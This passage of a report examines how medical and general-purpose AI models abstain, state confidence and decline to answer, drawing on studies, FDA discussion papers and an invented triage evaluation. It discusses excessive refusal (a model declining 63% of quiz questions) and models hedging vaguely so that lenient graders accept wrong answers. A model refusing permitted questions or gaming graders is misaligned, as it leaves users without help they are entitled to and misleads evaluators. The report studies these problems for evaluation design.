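The model abstained in only 5 of the 38 cases where it should have (13%), and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily, because five of its seven abstentions were justified. But abstention was right in 78% of all 49 cases, so random abstentions would have been justified about as often. The model abstained in 18% of the cases where an answer was possible and in 13% of those where it wasn't, so these few cases give no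 sign that missing information made it more likely to abstain.

The instructions may also have discouraged abstention. The basic prompt told the model that one option was correct and asked it to do its best to choose it. The prompt mentioned no penalty for a wrong answer, much like an exam in which wrong guesses lose no marks. A fairer test of the models' judgement would state a penalty and check whether they abstained more often as it rose.

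The human check covered only Qwen models. The full study also included small open models and four from OpenAI, the newest of which was GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The researchers left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not reveal the probabilities they needed. The figure of 5 in 38 therefore applies to one older family of models under one set of instructions, and is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

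### Physicians and models marking the same answers

Abstention also matters when a model grades other models' answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians with nine models as graders. Five models each answered 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state exam. The physicians and grading models marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. The guidelines told physicians to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently, and the models used the same criteria.

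| Grader | Abstention, easiest questions | Abstention, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 1.38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.62% |

Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall. The other two, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, also agreed least with the physicians. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, and it agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 87.8% of answers in a shared set of 200 questions. An individual physician agreed with the majority of the other nine physicians on 88.3%. The comparison slightly favours the physicians because their figure excludes answers they declined to judge, while the model had to judge them all.

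The physicians' higher abstention rate does not prove that they knew their limits better. A neurologist may abstain on a question about childhood infections that a model with broad medical knowledge can judge. The same physicians also rated each question's difficulty, so a physician who felt unsure could both rate a question as hard and abstain on it. Abstention rates also varied widely among physicians, with the middle half ranging from 7% to 41% on the hardest questions.

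Researchers can't show that the models should have abstained more without knowing whether the models' errors were concentrated on the answers where physicians abstained. Philipp and colleagues used mostly small or fast models on their lowest reasoning settings, and the scoring did not reward abstaining. Larger models with more time to reason might behave differently.

### Stated confidence on brain scans

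Vision-language models can state how confident they are in an answer, and a hospital might use that number to decide which answers to accept. A November 2026 brain-scan study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested this with eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study used 1,206 single MRI slices from 150 patients with glioma and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers. Each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

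No confidence threshold met the 5% error limit on the patients' scans, so no model could have scored above zero at t = 0.95 by using one, and each model would have done better by declining every slice. At t = 0.9, Gemma-4-12B could at least have broken even by answering 24.4% of the slices.

The stated confidence depended mostly on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 97% when it reported a tumour and 90.5% when it reported none, and these averages were the same whether it was right or wrong. If the hospital tolerated a 20% error rate, it could have accepted every "tumour" answer from this model regardless of confidence, which would have covered 52% of the patients' slices. The best confidence threshold covered 48%.

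The models' confidence scores also did little to identify difficult cases. MedGemma-4B, which has extra medical training, gave an average confidence of 95% but missed more than half of the slices with marked abnormalities. Qwen3.6-27B found the largest abnormalities nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence was 96% for the largest and 95% for the smallest.

A confident answer can also become much less reliable when abnormalities are rarer. About 70% of the glioma patients' slices showed an abnormality, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices had shown an abnormality, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 81% of those answers would have been wrong.

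Some of the apparent errors may come from the reference standard. Specialists had outlined abnormalities using several types of scan, so an outlined abnormality might not have been visible on the single slice the model saw. When the researchers kept only large abnormalities and clear-cut negatives, four retested models still failed the 5% limit. A radiologist would also normally see the whole scan and the patient's history. The study tested only the confidence that models stated, and Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite other work in which a model's internal probabilities were more useful. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and the study included none of the leading closed models.

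### Objections to penalising wrong answers

The size of the penalty can look arbitrary because, as Kalai and colleagues agree, the harm from a wrong answer depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose stating the confidence target in the question and testing each model at several targets. Every model then faces the same known rule, and a model that adjusts well can come first at every target, so the test is fair even if the targets were picked at random. A hospital would still have to decide which target to use. A medical version would also need separate penalties for missed cancers and false alarms, because a single penalty treats them as equally harmful.

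Developers may worry that people will stop using a model that often declines to answer. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, which would frustrate many users. The United Nations University (UNU) sees confidence targets as a way for companies to balance helpfulness against accuracy. The scoring rule already discourages needless refusals. At a confidence target of t = 0.75, a model that declines a question it had a 90% chance of getting right gives up 0.6 points on average. With a target of zero, the same model should always make its best guess, so a company could offer both a cautious setting and one that always answers. The SimpleQA experiments didn't measure how many refusals users would tolerate.

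A model might also learn to hedge. Declining every question earns nothing, but vague answers are harder to score. If a model replies that a cough "could be pneumonia, though other causes are possible", the grader has to decide whether that counts as an answer. Many benchmarks use another language model as the grader, and these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. A test can prevent this by accepting only one definite answer or a plain "I don't know", as a multiple-choice exam does, but it then gives no credit for a useful reply such as "probably pneumonia, about 70%". Kalai and colleagues chose the three categories of right, wrong and declined for simplicity, and they would like future tests to handle partial confidence.

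Finally, a model trained with stated confidence targets might be cautious only when the prompt includes one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, and someone asking about chest pain will not mention a nine-point penalty for wrong answers. Researchers could test for this by asking the same medical questions with and without a stated target, and comparing how often the model declines and how often its answers are wrong.

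## Which clinical evaluation rules carry over to general-purpose models

A manufacturer of diagnostic software has to state its intended use, and evaluators can design tests around that use. General-purpose models have no such limit, so a person may ask the same chatbot about a drug dose, chest pain and a letter to a landlord. Some device evaluation rules depend on a narrow use, but others only require evaluators to count every outcome, which is possible for any system that can decline to answer.

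### What the FDA has published on generative devices

US regulators have begun to consider how device evaluation might apply to generative AI, which produces new text or images instead of choosing from fixed outputs. The main document is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. It is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for future applications.

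The FDA would grade each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Software that only provides information carries little risk when it recommends hydrocortisone for poison ivy, but much more when it advises someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may rank as riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

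The FDA's discussion paper lists ten areas for testing. One covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, and treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Refusing too often and sending too many people to emergency care also count as failures. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not specify how much testing each level of risk would require.

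Covington expects that formal FDA policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later. The agency also has to consider more than 500 comments on generative devices, which offer widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Sources disagree about whether any medical device that uses generative AI is already on the market. MedTech Dive reports that no device uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 with a language-model function supervised by a clinician. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the two accounts may differ only on whether such a design counts as regulated use of generative AI.

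### A foundation model with four kinds of finding

In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay. The software uses a foundation model, which developers train broadly and then adapt to particular tasks. It marks four categories of suspected abnormality (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026), including lung nodules and problems in the space around the lungs, such as air that can make a lung collapse. The FDA cleared it for use alongside a radiologist's own assessment (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

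The foundation model's broad training makes little difference to how the device rules apply here. The input is one kind of image and each category is present or absent, so evaluators can calculate sensitivity, specificity and an answer rate as they would for an older device. They have more to evaluate when DeepHealth adds findings, because each one needs its own threshold and count of non-answers. DeepHealth expects the foundation model to speed up these additions.

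### Where "indeterminate" fits in a drafted report

Software that drafts whole radiology reports is further from a yes-or-no test. At least two companies have an FDA breakthrough designation for such software, which gives them closer contact with the agency but not permission to sell it. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that Aidoc received the designation in June 2026 for First Read, which drafts text about chest X-rays. Harrison.ai announced its designation in November, for software that also uses earlier images and the patient's history. A radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report it drafts.

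A report covers many findings, and the software may give confident results for some and uncertain results for others. Marking the whole patient "indeterminate" would discard the confident results, so each finding should be labelled present, absent or not assessed, with a reason. If an X-ray cuts off the bottom of the left lung, the draft report should state that the area is missing and could contain fluid. If the draft didn't mention fluid, the radiologist could assume there was none.

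On a slide from an FDA presentation on generative AI, the prompt requests a report on one chest X-ray. The clinician's report beside it describes fluid around the right lung as "unchanged", which a doctor can write only after comparing the X-ray with an earlier image or report. Software that has only the one X-ray should mark the comparison as not assessed, even if "unchanged" appears often in the reports it learned from.

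The rate of non-answers differs greatly depending on whether they are counted per finding or per report. Suppose the software checks 14 findings in each report and marks 2% of all findings as not assessed. If these gaps were independent, about 25% of reports would contain at least one. A hospital needs the rate per report to plan its radiologists' time, while a radiologist needs the rate for a particular finding to decide how far to trust the draft on it.

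The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In internal tests on 14 findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed and omitted the other 37%. These figures don't show whether the drafts described those areas as normal or left them undetermined, or how often a draft described an abnormality that wasn't there. A radiologist who saves time by trusting the draft may be less likely to catch an omission or a false finding.

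### The rules one by one

| Rule | Example from devices | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use and population | IDx-DR: adults with diabetes, one camera model | Only to a specific product or test |
| Thresholds fixed before the test | Canvas Dx: minimum predictive values | Yes, with unseen questions |
| Answer rate beside accuracy | IDx-DR: 96.1% imageability | Yes |
| Every case kept in the count | FDA's 2007 statistical guidance | Yes |
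| Minimum answer rate | No general requirement | No, penalties work better |
| Named recipient for each non-answer | IDx-DR: retest or refer | Only with a service behind the model |
| Approved limits on threshold changes | Canvas Dx: change control plan | Partly |
| Monitoring in use | Vara: checks at each screening site | Partly |

**Defined use and population.** An evaluator can write a statement of intended use for a product, such as a chatbot that helps adults decide whether a new symptom needs same-day care, but not for a model that answers anything. The FDA takes this approach and would test the finished device as users receive it, not the foundation model alone. A chat can drift outside the stated use, for example by starting with general information and ending with instructions, so the test has to include long conversations, some of which drift this way.

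Setting the pass mark and the penalties before the test stops a developer from choosing whichever threshold makes the results look best. With general-purpose models, a public test's questions may also have been in the training data. The FDA names this contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, so evaluators would have to keep their questions secret or write new ones. It is less clear where the pass mark should come from. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA does not discuss how manufacturers should set the design requirements behind acceptance criteria when outputs vary, and argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk and testing methods.

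The rules on reporting the answer rate and full counts are the easiest to carry over, and the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues already give the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined. A chatbot can also fail to answer because a content filter blocks the reply, the reply breaks off, or the model rejects an uploaded photograph as too blurred. Each of these needs its own row in the table. The model may also answer a question on one run and refuse it on the next, so evaluators should ask each question several times and in different words, as the FDA also proposes, and count every run.

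**Minimum answer rate.** Medical device rules offer little guidance on setting a minimum answer rate for general-purpose models. A developer could meet a minimum by letting the model guess more, a problem that penalties for wrong answers avoid. Comparing the model with clinicians given the same questions is better than setting a fixed minimum. If family doctors who saw only the written questions would decline to advise on 30% of them, a model that declines 35% is hardly overcautious.

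The rule that every referral needs a named recipient can carry over to a general-purpose model in a hospital, where every declined question can go to a nurse. A chatbot on someone's phone can only suggest a service, such as an emergency number or a pharmacist, and usually can't check that the person contacted the service. This problem is especially serious in mental health. An FDA advisory committee that discussed generative mental health devices in November 2025 called for clear escalation protocols, according to Mondaq.

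**Limits on later changes.** Cognoa controls the thresholds of Canvas Dx and has an approved plan for changing them. A firm that builds a health product on another company's model has less control. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model may influence when the product refuses. An update by the model's developer could therefore change how often the product answers, even if the firm changed nothing. This makes limits on later changes more necessary for these products and harder to enforce. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect such updates. It has also suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which developers would describe their models and commit to announcing changes. After each update, the firm could rerun the original test to see whether refusals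 or errors had increased.

**Monitoring in use.** A provider can easily track refusals by topic every day, much as Vara tracks its screening sites, but errors are harder to track because the provider seldom learns what was wrong with the user. The FDA suggests that independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs. These reviewers would catch bad advice but miss a serious illness that nobody could have recognised from the conversation.

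The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports the trade because it would lower those companies' costs before launch and give the FDA more evidence. Lenz says the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. The trade makes sense for errors that are frequent and easy to recognise, but not for rare missed emergencies, which could take years to show up in monitoring.

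### What does not move easily

Many health questions have no single right answer. The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). This works reasonably well for judging whether a fever needs attention today, but less well for advice on living with arthritis, where a panel might accept a dozen different replies. Physicians in the German study sometimes disagreed even about the flashcard answers, so small differences between models may reflect the choice of panel. At an earlier FDA advisory meeting, an agency scientist, Dr. Badano, described two alternatives to expert review. Standard datasets allow large comparisons, but developers can tune a model too closely to them, and using another AI as the judge requires careful oversight.

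Evaluators also rarely know how often people ask each type of question. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about medicines and 50% of questions about symptoms. Its answer rate is 72.5% in a test with equal numbers of each, but 90.5% in real use if nine in ten questions are about medicines. A screening programme can count its patients, but an outside evaluator depends on the chatbot's provider to publish the mix of topics.

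The harm from an error differs from one user to the next. An unnecessary trip to the emergency department may take an hour of one person's time and leave another with a large bill and a day's lost wages, so no single penalty for that error suits both.

Caveats and partial answers are hard to classify, but according to the FDA's discussion paper, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less of an instruction. Evaluators could therefore score a reply by the action it recommends, so "Probably a pulled muscle, but see a doctor if you're worried" would count as advice to wait.

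A model that asks a follow-up question may still give an answer later in the conversation. Evaluations should therefore report the answer rate both after the first reply and at the end of the conversation, just as they should report results before and after a photograph is retaken after eye drops.

Many users of general-purpose models have no clinician to turn to, and this difference from medical diagnostic AI is the hardest to overcome. Even the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed somewhat more diagnoses after an AI abstained than when they had no AI. Someone at home with stomach pain may take "I can't tell" as reassurance, and testing the model without users cannot show this.

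### A sketch of one evaluation

The hypothetical design below draws on the device rules, the penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues, and the FDA's discussion paper. It tests a chatbot that adults ask whether a new symptom needs same-day care. Nobody has run the test, and the counts are invented.

1. Researchers draw 1,000 cases at random from real questions, with the users' consent. Trained actors present each case, so they can answer the model's follow-up questions.
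2. Three clinicians with no ties to the developer decide which cases were urgent. Any they cannot settle stay in the count in a separate row.
3. Each conversation ends with advice to get care today, advice to wait, or a non-answer that directs the person to a nurse's telephone line.
4. Correct advice earns 1 point, a non-answer earns 0 and a false alarm costs 1. A missed urgent case costs 3, 9 or 49 points, and the researchers publish all three levels in advance.
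5. In a separate pilot with real users, researchers contact people a week later to find out what they did.

With these penalties, advising someone to wait improves a model's score only if the chance that the case is urgent is below 25%, 10% or 2%, depending on the level. Advising care today improves the score only if that chance is above 50%. The researchers would run the test both with and without telling the model the penalties.

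In this example, 100 cases are urgent and the clinicians could settle all 1,000. Model A always answers, and Model B sometimes declines.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, advised to get care today | 85 | 70 |
| Urgent, advised to wait | 15 | 4 |
| Urgent, no answer | 0 | 26 |
| Not urgent, advised to wait | 765 | 635 |
| Not urgent, advised to get care today | 135 | 55 |
| Not urgent, no answer | 0 | 210 |
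| Answer rate | 100% | 76.4% |
| Points if a missed case costs 3 | 670 | 638 |
| Points if a missed case costs 9 | 580 | 614 |
| Points if a missed case costs 49 | −20 | 454 |

Model A scores highest at the lowest penalty, and Model B at the other two. A model that sent everyone for same-day care would score −800 at every penalty, and one that declined every question would score zero.

The follow-up could reverse the result. Suppose only a third of the people who got no answer call the nurse, similar to the share of patients who saw an ophthalmologist in the Pittsburgh eye programme. About 17 of the 26 urgent cases would then go without care. Adding the four people Model B wrongly advised to wait brings its total to 21, compared with 15 for Model A. Model B leaves fewer urgent cases without care only if more than 15 of the 26 call. This assumes that everyone follows definite advice and that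 the nurse recognises every urgent case. The real share of callers may be higher than a third, because calling a nurse is easier than attending an appointment, but the points table alone would not show this problem.

A random sample of 1,000 cases would also be too small to measure missed emergencies well. If 100 of those cases were urgent and the model missed four, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Researchers could add several hundred urgent cases and weight the results to match the real proportion of urgent cases. The FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes for generative AI devices, so it has not settled this question.

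### Arguments for and against the device template

The best argument for borrowing from device evaluation is that full counts let people with different priorities reach their own conclusions without first agreeing on how to score a non-answer. A hospital that considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad as a false alarm can recalculate each model's scores from its six counts.

Some researchers would go further and assess medical AI much as medical boards assess doctors. Innolitics' list of works the FDA cites includes a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, as well as papers by Patel and Blumenthal and by Freyer and colleagues. This approach could give non-answers more credit than device rules do, because a supervisor can praise a junior doctor for calling a senior colleague at the right time. Business groups are more cautious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments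 on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading risk by independence and consequences, but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

The most serious objection to carrying over device rules is that they often require manufacturers to report non-answers but don't reward correct answers. Canvas Dx left most of the children in its trial without a result, and giving more of them correct results would not have improved its standing in that assessment. A benchmark that copied the device rules without also penalizing wrong answers and rewarding correct ones could replace models that guess too much with models that decline too much.

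The FDA warns in its discussion paper that existing evaluation approaches for software "with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not be appropriate" for generative devices. Device law may not cover many chatbots. Covington notes that the paper does not settle which functions count as medical devices, and the FDA did not address whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Some in the industry want less review even for conventional software. *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices*, from the National Center for Health Research in February 2026, responds to a petition to exempt certain radiology detection, diagnosis and triage software from premarket notification.

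These objections are strong reasons not to expect device regulation to make general-purpose models more cautious. But they don't weaken the case for counting every outcome, which needs no new legal authority. Benchmark operators could publish full counts and add penalties themselves. A hospital could require the same counts from every supplier before signing a contract, and apply penalties that reflect its own patients and staff.
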